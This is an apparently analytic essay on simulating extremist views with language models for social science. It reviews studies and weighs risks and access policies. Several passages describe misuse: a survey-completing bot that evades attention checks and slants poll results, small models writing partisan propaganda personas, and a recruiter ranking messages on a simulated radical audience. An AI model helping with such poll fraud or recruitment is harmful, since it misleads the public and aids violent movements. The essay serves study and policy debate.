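Some research needs a model that can speak as an extremist, but less than the case for wide steerability suggests. A researcher who wants to know how common a view is can ask a model for a percentage without having it express the view. Few kinds of research need long, convincing speech from a simulated extremist, and those simulations will be especially hard to check against real people.

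Three uses of simulation require a model that can represent people with rare or extreme views. The first is piloting surveys. A pollster writing questions about political violence would want to know beforehand whether people who support it will find an answer that fits their view, or will be offended by the wording and stop. The second is research on prejudice and radicalisation, where hateful or recruiting material could distress or harm human participants. The third is simulating societies in which a few committed people matter, like the person in Granovetter's model who starts the protest alone.

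### The case for simulating people

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that simulation is a promising method for social science despite its poor record so far. They accept that simulated people are too alike, misrepresent some groups, agree too readily, reach their answers differently from humans and may fail in unfamiliar settings, but they think researchers can make progress on all five problems. They consider simulations good enough already for pilots and exploratory studies, where finding an interesting possibility can matter more than avoiding a false alarm. Later uses could include experiments that nobody can run on people, such as testing a large change in government policy.

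Anthis and colleagues agree with Lyman and colleagues that a simulation should reproduce people's prejudices and false beliefs. They add that refusals can harm a study even when a researcher gets around them, because rewording the prompt may also change what is being studied.

Some of the best evidence they cite, however, comes from asking a model to predict how people would respond, as an outside expert might, rather than to role-play them. Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans. On a correlation measure adjusted for measurement error, it scored 91%, compared with 84% for laypeople. Anthis and colleagues recommend trying this approach more often, and expect its advantage over role-play to grow as developers train models more heavily to follow instructions. They also point out that Hewitt and colleagues didn't separate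 out the results that people found hard to predict, which are the ones where a simulation would help most.

Even Recht, who doubts that silicon sampling measures anything, calls language models excellent at prediction. He cites new work by Eva Vivalt in which the models forecast the outcomes of registered economics trials surprisingly well.

### A few extremists among a hundred agents

*When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) studied committed minorities with a framework called EXAM. Each simulated society had 104 language-model agents that played people, remembered earlier exchanges and influenced one another through messages. Most had ordinary personas. A few, usually five, were prompted never to change their position and to give the lowest or highest answer on every relevant question.

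In an election scenario, the agents interacted for up to five rounds. They answered questions on scales from 1 to 7 about six topics, including misinformation and hostility to the establishment. One model played all the agents in a society.

| Model | Average shift towards the extremists' answers | Agents near either end of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.78 points | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.89 points | 78% |
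| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2.86 points | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.90 points | 42% |

The same model played both the extremists and their audience, so the shift may have been smaller for Claude because its extremists argued less persuasively or because its ordinary agents were harder to persuade.

In a financial-crisis scenario, the average shift was 2.80 points with one extremist and 2.83 with ten. Chen and colleagues measured the shift from a survey taken before the interaction, and they had no comparison society that discussed the crisis without an extremist, so the result doesn't show how much of the shift the extremists caused. One committed person may be enough to spread panic, but agents who discuss failing banks for several rounds may become more alarmed anyway. If the discussion itself caused most of the shift, the number of extremists would make little difference, which is consistent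 with the result.

The team did make such a comparison using the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. GPT-5.5's agents cooperated 95% of the time without extremists and 83% of the time when some agents always defected. Five defectors, the study's default number, would lower the rate by about 5 points through their own choices. The remaining drop of 7 or 8 points suggests that the other agents also cooperated less, so this is better evidence that a small group can change a simulated society.

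Chen and colleagues warn against reading any of these results as direct evidence about human societies. They also note that the shifts may depend on how they worded the extremists' prompts, and that they tested only one population size and a few kinds of network.

The models had the range the study required, and none refused prompts that called for stories of election fraud and encouragement of bank runs. The extremists didn't need to resemble real ones, because the prompts fixed their answers in advance. The ordinary agents in the audience may have been the unrealistic part, since they moved almost three points on a seven-point scale within five rounds. A wider range wouldn't make them respond more like people.

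### Simulated radicalisation

In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) simulated attempts to radicalize someone through conversation. One copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, played a person based on one of 3,309 respondents to the General Social Survey. A second copy tried to make one of that person's beliefs more extreme over 30 turns.

In the "resonance" condition, the second copy focused on a belief that the simulated person already considered important, such as the benefits of spending time outdoors. In the "persuasion" condition, it promoted a belief the person considered unimportant, such as the idea that mountains are more inspiring than beaches. Each condition had a control in which the second copy discussed the same belief neutrally.

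Every five turns, the team asked the simulated person:

- how important the belief was;
- how warmly they felt towards its supporters and opponents;
- how much money and time they would give to it;
- whether they would accept violent protest or go to war for it.

These questions and answers stayed out of the conversation, so they couldn't influence what came next.

Both conditions raised every measure above its control. Persuasion, however, increased support for violent protest only slightly, and only after about ten turns. Resonance had the larger effect throughout. It also strengthened related beliefs but hardly changed a belief the person considered unimportant. The team tried seven tactics, including flattery and criticism of opponents, and none worked best on every measure. Two other open models gave similar results.

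The implications of these results for radicalisation are unclear. Few real people would become readier to go to war over mountains and beaches, so part of the effect may come from a small model's tendency to go along with a conversation. The unimportant belief stayed stable, so the model didn't simply raise all its answers, but a model only following the topic could produce the same pattern. Some simulated people also dropped their role and said they were a neutral AI without feelings or money. Removing those replies didn't change the main findings.

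Seckin and colleagues write that "AI agents are not models of humans" and that their study concerns the weaknesses of AI agents. They add that trying to radicalise real people would raise serious ethical problems. Those problems are the main reason to use a simulation, but they also mean there are no human results from the same experiment to compare with the simulated ones.

### Four demands on a model

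In *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) advise researchers to define their target of inference, the broader conclusion that a model's output is supposed to support. That target determines how to test the model and, in research on extreme views, what the model has to be able to say.

| What the model produces | Research that needs it | What the model must be able to do |
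|---|---|---|
| The share of a group that holds a view | Estimating how common a view is, or how many people to recruit | State a percentage, without expressing the view |
| A survey option, chosen as a member | Simulated samples, and studies of which opinions go together | Choose the extreme option for the right people at the right rate |
| A short reason in a member's voice | Piloting open questions, and studying how people justify a prejudice | Write a few sentences that may be hateful |
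| Sustained persuasive speech | Simulated recruitment, and societies whose members influence one another | Argue for the view at length and adapt to replies |

Faithful simulation does not require a wide range of values when the goal is to estimate percentages, but it does for the other three uses. Even for those, the range can stop well short of persuasive extremist speech. For piloting a survey, and for most research on what prejudiced people believe, the model only has to choose answers and give short reasons. A study of how people react to hateful messages needs a model that can play the audience, and the researcher can take the messages themselves from real posts or leaflets.

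The case for sustained speech is strongest in simulated societies and simulated recruitment, because the speaker has to respond to what others say. Professional training may also need it. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, suggest that simulated patients could help train psychiatrists on difficult cases. Similarly, a counsellor who works with people leaving violent movements could practise on a simulated member. That conversation would have to be long and realistic, but the simulated member could be evasive or confused and wouldn't need to be good at winning converts.

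A failed simulation doesn't prove that a model's range is too narrow. Argyle and colleagues list four possible causes of failure: the task is beyond any language model, it is beyond the model in use, post-training interferes, or the prompt is poor. Only interference from post-training supports the case for a less restricted model. They propose addressing it with a more careful prompt, a model from another developer, or further training by the researcher.

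### Stating a group's opinions and answering as a member

Stating what percentage of a group holds an opinion requires the least range from a model, and aligned models are fairly good at it. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu and colleagues scored three models against opinion in 66 countries and regions, where 1 is a perfect match. The models' stated percentages scored 0.84–0.88, while the probabilities they assigned to answers when responding as a typical member scored 0.77–0.80. The stated percentages scored higher because they better matched the spread of opinion. The two methods were about equally good at finding a country's most common answer.

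The two methods often gave different results for the same group. On 37% of the questions, the option with the highest estimated percentage wasn't the one the model was most likely to choose when answering as a member of the group. For example, a model can estimate that most of a group supports a law but, at a temperature of zero, choose "oppose" every time it answers as a member. Checking a model's percentages therefore doesn't test the persona-based samples a researcher later draws from it.

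Liu and colleagues propose mixing the two:

mixed share = w × answer probability + (1 − w) × stated percentage

Suppose a model estimates that a group splits 40/45/15 among three answers, but assigns them probabilities of 90%, 10% and 0% when answering as a member. If the second distribution gets a weight w of 0.2, the mixture is 50/38/12. The first answer now leads, as it does when the model answers as a member, and the third keeps most of its estimated share.

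Across six models and three sets of survey questions, mixing increased agreement with the models' own most likely answers from 72% to 96%. But the match with real opinion became slightly worse, with the share of answers that would have to change rising from 28.8% to 33.8%. The stated percentages are therefore better for estimating how common a view is.

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage for predicting a person's answers over answering as that person. Four models answered 101 questions from the World Values Survey, either as a person from a given country or as a forecaster predicting that person's answer. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the model's answers to the country's real answers, compared with the model's default answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

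| Model | Answering as a person | Predicting a person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

The gains are modest given that GPT-5.4 started 0.343 away from the real answers. Each prompt produced only one answer per question, so the test measures how close a model came to a country's typical views but not whether it would include minority views.

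Changing how a model is prompted doesn't seem to undo all the effects of post-training. Binz and colleagues collected almost 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychological experiments and measured the probability that models assigned to each response. Base models beat their aligned versions in almost every comparison, and the result held across prompt formats. Overconfidence can't fully explain the gap, because the aligned models' most likely answers were also less accurate. Shapira and colleagues found that base models also led in long games, again across prompt formats.

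The average difference for models trained to follow instructions was small, at 0.11 standard deviations, but it grew from 0.02 in the Qwen2 family to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Adding facts about the participant, such as age, nationality and clinical diagnosis, had almost no effect on either kind of model.

These findings fit those of Grief-Albert and colleagues, who found that base models were better at answering as individuals, although aligned models gave better percentages in two of three pairs. None of these studies tested fringe views separately, so either advantage could be smaller for those views.

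### When nobody can check the simulation

Simulation is most attractive for groups that surveys can't reach, but researchers have the least data for checking simulations of those groups. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of dealing with this problem.

Some researchers test a simulation against human data and then trust it in cases where no such data exist. They might show that a model reproduces the views of conservatives and then use it to study a violent far-right movement. Hullman and colleagues argue that this approach can't support firm conclusions. The model may have seen the test questions in training. Its errors may also vary with the trait under study, which can distort a result even when the errors are small on average. In one simulation they cite, 95% confidence intervals based on labels that were 90% accurate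 contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

A model's success at simulating people on ordinary subjects is an especially poor guide to how well it simulates prejudice. Hullman and colleagues cite a study in which Cui and colleagues used models to replicate 156 experiments. The share of main effects that the models reproduced fell from 77% to 42% on sensitive topics such as race and gender.

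Other researchers use simulation only to explore. They simulate many possible studies, pick the most promising and run those with people. A mistake in the simulation then does less harm because the human study can expose it. This suits survey pilots well, since the pollster will question real people anyway.

Exploration can still waste effort. In the same replication, models reproduced up to 81% of the effects found in people, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that weren't significant in people. Suppose 10 out of 100 ideas are correct and a model performs at both rates. It would produce significant results for about 8 of the correct ideas and 75 of the others, so an idea with a significant result would be no more likely to be correct than one picked at random. Ranking ideas by the size of the simulated effect might work better, but Hullman and colleagues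 warn that such rankings are coarser than they look.

The third approach, statistical calibration, combines a human sample with a larger simulated one:

estimate = human average − λ × (simulated average for the same people − simulated average for the larger sample)

Suppose 40% of 200 real members of a movement support some tactic. A model simulating those 200 people gives 70%, and it gives 66% for 10,000 other simulated members. With λ at 0.5, the estimate is 40 − 0.5 × (70 − 66) = 38%. The model greatly overstates support in both simulated averages, so most of the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other, leaving a small adjustment for how the 200 people differ from the larger sample.

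The human data prevent the model from biasing the estimate, provided that the samples are large enough and the real and simulated members come from the same population. The gain in precision depends on ρ, the correlation between real and simulated answers. If the simulated sample is very large and λ has its best value, n real people give the same precision as n/(1 − ρ²) would without the model. At a correlation of 0.2, about what Peng and colleagues' digital twins achieved, 200 people give the same precision as 208 would without the model.

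Actual gains have been modest too. Hullman and colleagues report that adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones was equivalent to adding at most 1,275 people, and that a study with 100 human responses gained the equivalent of up to 14% more. At that rate, a survey of 60 members of a fringe group would be at most as informative as one of 68.

Calibration also can't correct for members who never answer surveys. If the most committed members refuse to take part, the correction will pull the simulation towards the views of the less committed ones who do. If no members take part, the formula has no human average to correct the model with. A researcher could still use the simulated members' answers to decide what to look for in court records or ask in interviews with former members, but not to report what the movement believes.

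## What harm could a model do if every extreme were reachable?

Inaccurate simulations can harm the groups they misrepresent, but other harms grow as simulations get better. Someone could add fake respondents to a poll, write propaganda in a group's voice, or test messages on a simulated audience before sending them to the real one. Models can already do parts of all three. But fake respondents mostly need ordinary opinions, and AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come mainly from how much information it provides. Testing messages on a simulated radical group depends most on the model being able to reach extreme views, and it also has the least evidence.

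### Fake respondents in real surveys

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that completes online surveys on its own. It used OpenAI's o4-mini, with a new persona for each run. Pollsters include attention checks in surveys to catch careless people and simple bots. The program passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, with 10 errors in 6,000 trials.

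Westwood slanted the program's answers with a one-line instruction. Telling it to favour Republicans raised their share of the simulated 2028 presidential vote from 38% to 97%, and telling it to favour Democrats cut the Republican share to 1%. The personas still reported about the same mix of party affiliations, so a pollster who checked the sample's political balance would not have noticed the slant.

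Westwood then calculated how many slanted answers it would have taken to change the leader in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. It would have taken between 10 and 52, and between 55 and 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error. These numbers are small mainly because the race was close. The polls averaged about 1,600 respondents, so a one-point lead amounts to about 16 people, and 17 extra answers for the other candidate would reverse it, whether they came from a model or a person.

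The calculation doesn't show that anyone could get those answers into a real poll. An attacker would need accounts with the company that recruits the respondents, and the company would have to select those accounts. Westwood thinks polls that recruit people by randomly sampling addresses are probably immune.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that he treats three different things as one:

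- people who use a chatbot to help with their answers;
- a program that completes a survey when someone gives it the link;
- a program that maintains an account with a survey company and answers survey after survey without human help.

Westwood demonstrated the second, but a threat to survey research as a whole would require the third. Such a program would need a believable account history and would have to evade checks for coordinated activity. Rothschild and colleagues also object that Westwood withheld his code, so nobody can verify his results. The criticism is fair, but publishing the code would have given the tool to anyone who wanted to corrupt a survey. *PNAS*, which published Westwood's study, rejected the reply. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific, which recruits survey respondents, and another used to advise the company.

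Two studies have looked for AI respondents on real survey platforms. One of them, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 sources, but about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's MTurk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The flagged responses were of poor quality and looked more like the work of older scripted bots than of language models. Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detection tool. Westwood, who declined to take part, points out that outside researchers can't check the tool.

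Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found higher rates. They used tests that only 2.4% of in-person respondents failed. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on MTurk. Some who failed may have looked up answers or pasted in text, and the samples were small, with 76 to 205 respondents each. Both studies found a serious problem on MTurk and a small one at most on Prolific, but their results differ for the platforms in between.

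Zhang and colleagues also invited experts to build programs that could pass as human. Only one was never caught, and its designer had full knowledge of the tests. That program took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 per survey to run, while participants earned $1. They conclude that nobody could make money this way, but a political attacker may not care about making money. At that price, 52 fake answers would cost about $324, plus whatever it cost to obtain the accounts and learn which tests the pollster uses.

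Little of this harm depends on a model reaching extremes. Westwood's program worked with ordinary partisan personas, even though it never endorsed two of the statements on a scale that measures people's "need for chaos". An attacker who wanted to make a hateful view look popular would need fake respondents to choose it, but that doesn't require a language model.

Dishonest respondents already make fringe views look more common than they are. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes a Pew survey of 11,114 American adults who had signed up to take surveys online. In November 2024, 10% claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and about 18% said yes to at least one of four such questions. Only about 1% of written answers looked like AI text. When false claims are this common, a survey of this kind can't reliably show whether 2% or 10%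 of people support political violence.

### Propaganda in a group's own voice

A model that can write like a member of a group could write posts for many fake accounts posing as members. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) tested whether small models running on ordinary computers can keep up political personas. Four models wrote 11,520 replies to discussions on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The personas ranged from far left to far right, and the models never refused. One of the four, Qwen3, also rated how well all the replies, including its own, fitted the persona's style, tone and politics, and typical scores were a little above 4 out of 5.

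The far-left and far-right personas became more extreme in an argument. Depending on the model, 42–64% of their replies to the original post counted as extreme, compared with 69–85% of their replies to a counter-argument.

These results show that extreme personas are easy to reach with small models, but not that the text would convince anyone. Olejnik didn't measure persuasion, and no humans rated the replies. To count as extreme, a reply had to be forceful and contain typical cues, such as nationalist themes for the far right. A caricature could meet both conditions and still sound false to real members of the group.

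*When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026) cites an experiment in which 43.5% of people agreed with a claim after reading propaganda by GPT-3, compared with 24.4% of a control group. This shows that AI propaganda can work, but not that it works better than human propaganda. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined studies that directly compared AI and human persuasion. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), so neither had a clear advantage.

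Newer models are more persuasive in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a human persuader. Ordinary people moved the ratings by 4.7 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, elite competitive debaters by 8.3 and AI by about 13. In a later experiment, AI was also more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to charity.

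The AI's advantage probably came from the amount of information it provided. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The AI's strategy was to provide information, which an ordinary assistant can do without taking on an extreme persona.

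There is less evidence that sounding like the audience helps. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) found, in a simulation without real people, that a persona with 90% similarity to its audience had only about 1.6% more influence than one with no similarity.

A propagandist therefore seems to gain more from a well-informed model than from one that can express a wide range of values. But these experiments mostly measured how one message or conversation affects one person. A hundred accounts that seem to belong to a community could also make a fringe view look common there. Imitating the community's voice accurately may matter more for that, because members notice outsiders. Researchers could test this with a harmless group, such as anglers, by giving real members the same arguments in the group's voice and in a neutral one.

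### Testing messages on a simulated audience

Suppose a recruiter for a violent movement has 100 draft messages and wants the one that will most attract lonely young men who already distrust the government. Testing all 100 on real people would be slow and might alert the police. With an accurate simulation of the group, the recruiter could ask simulated members how they feel about the movement before and after each message, then send only the message that most improved their view of it.

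The benefit depends on how well the simulated effects match the real ones. If both follow a bell curve, the expected gain over a message picked at random is:

gain = r × s × m

Here r is the correlation between simulated and real effects, s is the standard deviation of the real effects, and m depends on the number of messages and is about 2.5 for 100 messages. If s is one percentage point, a correlation of 0.2 gives a gain of 0.5 points and a correlation of 0.8 gives 2 points.

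The model's range matters here because a model that answers every persona as a moderate would pick the messages that work on moderates. But the model only has to choose survey answers as a member of the group would, which is much less than producing the sustained persuasive speech discussed in the previous section. A developer could therefore block hateful text without preventing this use.

The best evidence that such testing works comes from the 2026 *Nature* study in which GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 American experiments. Ashwini Ashokkumar's team also checked whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. In an article about the study, Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology points out that a model may refuse to write anti-vaccine messages but still help someone choose the most effective ones from an existing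 set. GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. That would mislead a researcher who needs to know the size of an effect, but not someone who only wants the best message, because doubling every prediction leaves the ranking unchanged.

Predictions about individuals are much weaker. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, where one reply in each pair had changed the original poster's mind and the other had not. The models played the poster and judged each reply separately. They were wrong 41–46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. If emotion draws people to the movement, a recruiter who relied on these models might discard the most effective messages.

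The two sets of results are compatible, because averaging over many people removes much of what makes individuals hard to predict, and a recruiter who sends one message to thousands of people only needs to predict their average reaction. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* reports a study of how people in Serbia react to social media posts. Its simulated users predicted individual reactions with a correlation of only 0.29, but the paper warns that thousands of such agents could still help someone spread a message.

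None of these studies tested messages on a simulated radical group and then on the real one, so the added danger from reaching extremes is an inference, as is much of the added benefit for research. A simulation that can't predict which messages attract people to a violent movement can't predict which ones would put them off either. But a recruiter needs less accuracy than a researcher, who has to be right when reporting what the movement's members believe. If a simulation slightly improves the choice of message, the recruiter gains a few followers and can see from the response whether it worked.

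### Do open-weight models make limits pointless?

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run the model privately, and retrain it. Limits on hosted models, which people reach through a company's servers, may therefore prevent little misuse. Olejnik makes a similar argument about secret propaganda campaigns, which have a strong reason to avoid hosted models because companies can detect and block misuse. He concludes that defenders should focus less on restricting access to models and more on detecting campaigns and disrupting the networks behind them.

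Before releasing a model, developers can train it not to write propaganda. Jose and colleagues found that such training significantly reduced the amount of propaganda Llama 3.1 wrote on request, while instructing GPT-4o not to write propaganda had almost no effect. But anyone who has a model's parameters can train it again. Spectrum Tuning, for example, reversed much of the narrowing caused by post-training.

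Open models may even be better than hosted ones for simulating people with extreme views, since many are available as base models, which are often better at answering as individuals. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) used human data to improve open models in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, and a well-funded propagandist could do the same.

The main reply is that ease, scale and quality still matter. Setting up an open model takes time and some skill, and many people who would type a request into a chatbot won't bother. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a hosted model if it could voice any extreme, and 50 of them would set up an open model if it couldn't. Limiting the hosted model then stops the other 950. If all 1,000 would do equal harm, that prevents 95% of the harm. But if the 50 would each do 100 times as much harm as each of the others,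 it prevents only about 16%. No one knows the real numbers, but limits could stop most misusers and still prevent little of the harm.

Hosted models have a less clear advantage for running personas at scale. A company's servers can run thousands of them for someone who lacks suitable hardware, but the company can also notice that one customer is doing this. An open model on a private computer is slower, but its use leaves no record with a company.

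Zhang and colleagues' tests caught every program built without knowledge of them, so an attacker who wants to corrupt well-protected surveys needs more than a basic model. Model quality may matter less for persuasion. Olejnik cites earlier work by Hackenburg and colleagues in which a specially trained version of Llama with 8 billion parameters matched or beat GPT-4o in several settings.

The argument from open models also weakens the case for making hosted models more steerable. If open models are good enough for propagandists, they are probably good enough for many researchers too. Researchers also have a reason to prefer open models, since companies can change or retire hosted models without notice, which, as Bickley notes, makes results hard to repeat. Anyone who argues that limits on hosted models seriously hold back research but hardly prevent any misuse would have to show that hosted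 models are much better than open ones for research but hardly better for propaganda.

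## How wide should the range be, and who should have access to it?

Someone has to decide which views a model may express. Sorensen and colleagues want models that people can steer to many perspectives "within an acceptable range", but they concede that the choice of perspectives may be subjective or arbitrary. They compare it to deciding which answers to a question are reasonable. They suggest one way to do that: survey a population, group similar answers, and poll people again on which groups are reasonable, requiring a minimum level of support for each group. Developers could then add their own restrictions, for instance for safety.

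### One survey question, three limits

Suppose 3% of adults in a survey strongly agree that violence against politicians is sometimes justified, 7% agree, and the rest are neutral or disagree. The limit on which views a model can be steered to express would fall in a different place depending on whether it was based on popular support, legality or likely harm.

A developer who required at least 5% support would remove "strongly agree" and keep "agree". A simulated national sample would then show about 7% agreeing in some form, instead of 10%. The effect on a small group could be much larger. If 40% of a violent movement's members strongly agree, the national threshold would remove all of their answers. Applying the threshold within the movement would keep them, but then almost any view could qualify if the group was defined narrowly enough. A support threshold also allows hateful views that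 are popular. If 60% of a country's people want to expel a minority, that view would qualify.

Most democracies allow people to give any answer to this question, but they restrict what people can say to others, and the restrictions vary. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 1969 ruling in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* protects speech that advocates violence, unless the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. In Britain, some glorification of terrorism is a crime. A simulated respondent's essay in defence of an assassin might therefore be legal in the United States and illegal in Britain.

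The likely harm from an answer depends more on how people use it than on how extreme it is. If 30 out of 1,000 simulated people strongly agree with a statement, a pollster can use those 30 to check a questionnaire, and a recruiter can use them to compare draft messages. A persona that only agrees might also write a more persuasive leaflet than one that strongly agrees.

The company that makes the model decides how wide the range is, sometimes with outside advice. OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave and changed some of its rules where they disagreed (*Collective alignment*, 2025). Anthropic is working with three organisations, including a free-speech think tank at Vanderbilt University, to review how its models handle freedom of expression. Consultation gives the public some say, but a survey of 1,000 people would include only about ten who hold a view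 shared by 1% of the population.

### A wide range for every user

The best argument for giving every user access to every view is that nobody can be trusted to set the limit. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* that the methods developers use to prevent harmful output work just as well for censorship and manipulation. For example, the same training that makes a model withhold bomb-making instructions can make it withhold historical facts.

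The main example is China, where rules issued in August 2023 require AI-generated content to align with "socialist core values". The regulator reportedly has companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are safe, and another 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A researcher who used such a model to simulate Chinese citizens would probably find few critics of the government, however many there really are.

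Private owners can do something similar. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, his company's model, and its tone soon changed.

Ball and Hackemann consider alignment necessary to prevent serious harm, and they don't conclude that developers should remove all limits. They recommend competition between different models, better auditing and public education. Their argument is mainly about who controls the limits, and it supports having many developers more than having no restrictions.

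Their analysis also reveals a danger in steerability. Of the control methods they compare, the easiest to change are those applied while the model is running, such as hidden instructions placed before the user's prompt. Such instructions should work especially well on a highly steerable model. The steerability that lets a pollster simulate any voter would also let a government that controls the service make the model answer every user as a party loyalist.

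If everyone had access to a wide range, a recruiter for a violent movement could also use the same tool as a pollster, and it would be more convenient than open models. Most researchers would gain little from the most dangerous part of the range, because few studies need sustained persuasive speech from a simulated extremist.

### Survey answers without propaganda

A developer could let anyone use a model to simulate an extremist's survey answers or describe what extremists believe, but block text that might persuade readers to adopt those beliefs. This would serve survey pilots and most research on prejudice, and simulated survey answers would be of little use to a propagandist.

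OpenAI's published rules are fairly close to this position, though stricter about what a persona may say. The *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, forbids them from writing anything that "praises, endorses, or aids" extremist agendas that promote violence, and from generating hateful content about groups defined by traits such as race or religion. Role-play can loosen some other rules. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to permit swearing. But the rules on extremism and hate have the highest level of authority, so a persona prompt can't override them.

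Both rules allow factual and critical discussion. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model may quote a leaflet that calls Jews "parasites" if it identifies the quotation as propaganda and explains why the language is harmful. Repeating the quotation without critical comment breaks the rule. In another example, the model should refuse to write a pamphlet to convince young people to join ISIS, but it may explain how such pamphlets work. Neither rule lists an exception for role-play, and a persona's defense of its own extremism is hard to describe as objective discussion.

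OpenAI updated the *Model Spec* in August 2026, and the summary in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentions no change to either rule. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, people may use the models for research, but they may not promote hate-based violence or circumvent the company's safeguards. For some other kinds of content, such as gore and hazardous information, OpenAI says a model shouldn't supply new disallowed material even for research that seems legitimate.

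Anthropic's *Usage Policy* focuses on what people do with a model. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such policies. Users may not incite or promote violent extremism or hateful behaviour, or create fake personas to mislead people about how widely a view is held. A clearly labelled simulation that stays in a research dataset seems to do neither. Anthropic's automatic safeguards might still block it, although the company notes that a block doesn't by itself mean the user has broken the policy. Researchers need Anthropic's permission before they try to get around a block.

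The table shows how these rules would probably apply to simulated supporters of a violent movement. The entries are interpretations of general rules, since neither company has ruled on these cases.

| What the model produces | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| An estimate of how many people support the movement | Permitted as factual discussion | Permitted |
| "Strongly agree", chosen as a supporter | Probably permitted | Permitted, unless someone presents it as a real person's answer |
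| Two sentences defending the movement's violence, in a supporter's voice | Probably forbidden | Probably permitted as research data, but safeguards may block it |
| A leaflet to recruit new members | Forbidden | Forbidden if it promotes the movement, and likely to be blocked |

A model's behaviour can differ from its developer's published rules. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the *Model Spec*. In the EXAM study of extremists in simulated societies, neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to play agents who spread stories of election fraud. Researchers therefore have to test which personas a model will play, and the results may change with the next version.

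The main weakness of this position is that a recruiter could still test messages, since that requires only simulated survey answers. The company could look for customers who test many messages on simulated radicals, but an agency trying to draw people away from the movement would test many too.

The reasons simulated supporters give for backing a movement are also hard to separate from propaganda. Asking 10,000 of them for two sentences each would produce 20,000 sentences in favour of the movement, and a propagandist could print the best twenty in a leaflet.

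### A narrow public model and wider access for researchers

Vetting users lets a company consider their purpose, which rules about text can't do reliably. The agency and the recruiter might send a model identical requests, but a reviewer who knows who they are can tell the two users apart. A company could then keep its public model narrow and give approved researchers a wider one.

In 2023, the psychologist Igor Grossmann and others called for access to raw models, before developers tune them to reduce bias. According to Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior*, Grossmann argues that engineers want models to represent "the world that should be", while social scientists study "the world that is", including its prejudices.

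By late 2026, researchers could download many open base models, but not the base versions of the most capable commercial ones. Companies offer vetted users wider access in other fields. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in its *Changelog* two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, for approved people who defend computer systems against attack. Anthropic lets users apply for adjusted safeguards through a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, but its policy lists no equivalent for social science. OpenAI can also exempt partners from some of its usage rules after reviewing the proposed use and its safeguards, but the example it gives is national security.

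These programmes suggest that vetting is practical, but a similar programme for social scientists wouldn't provide what Grossmann asked for. The existing programmes relax the restrictions on a finished model, whereas he wants the model as it was before post-training. Turning off refusals wouldn't restore the variety that post-training removes.

Base models have gaps too. Grossmann points out that language models leave out fringe and minority opinions, especially those of people who are less vocal or don't use social media. Access to a base model can't recover views that people never wrote down.

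Vetting also lets a company decide which research takes place. It might turn down a team that wants to expose its model's biases, or favour famous universities whose staff are easy to verify. Other researchers couldn't repeat an approved study unless they got the same access. An independent committee could review applications, much as ethics boards review studies with human participants, but the company would still have to agree to supply the model.

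### Models built only for simulation

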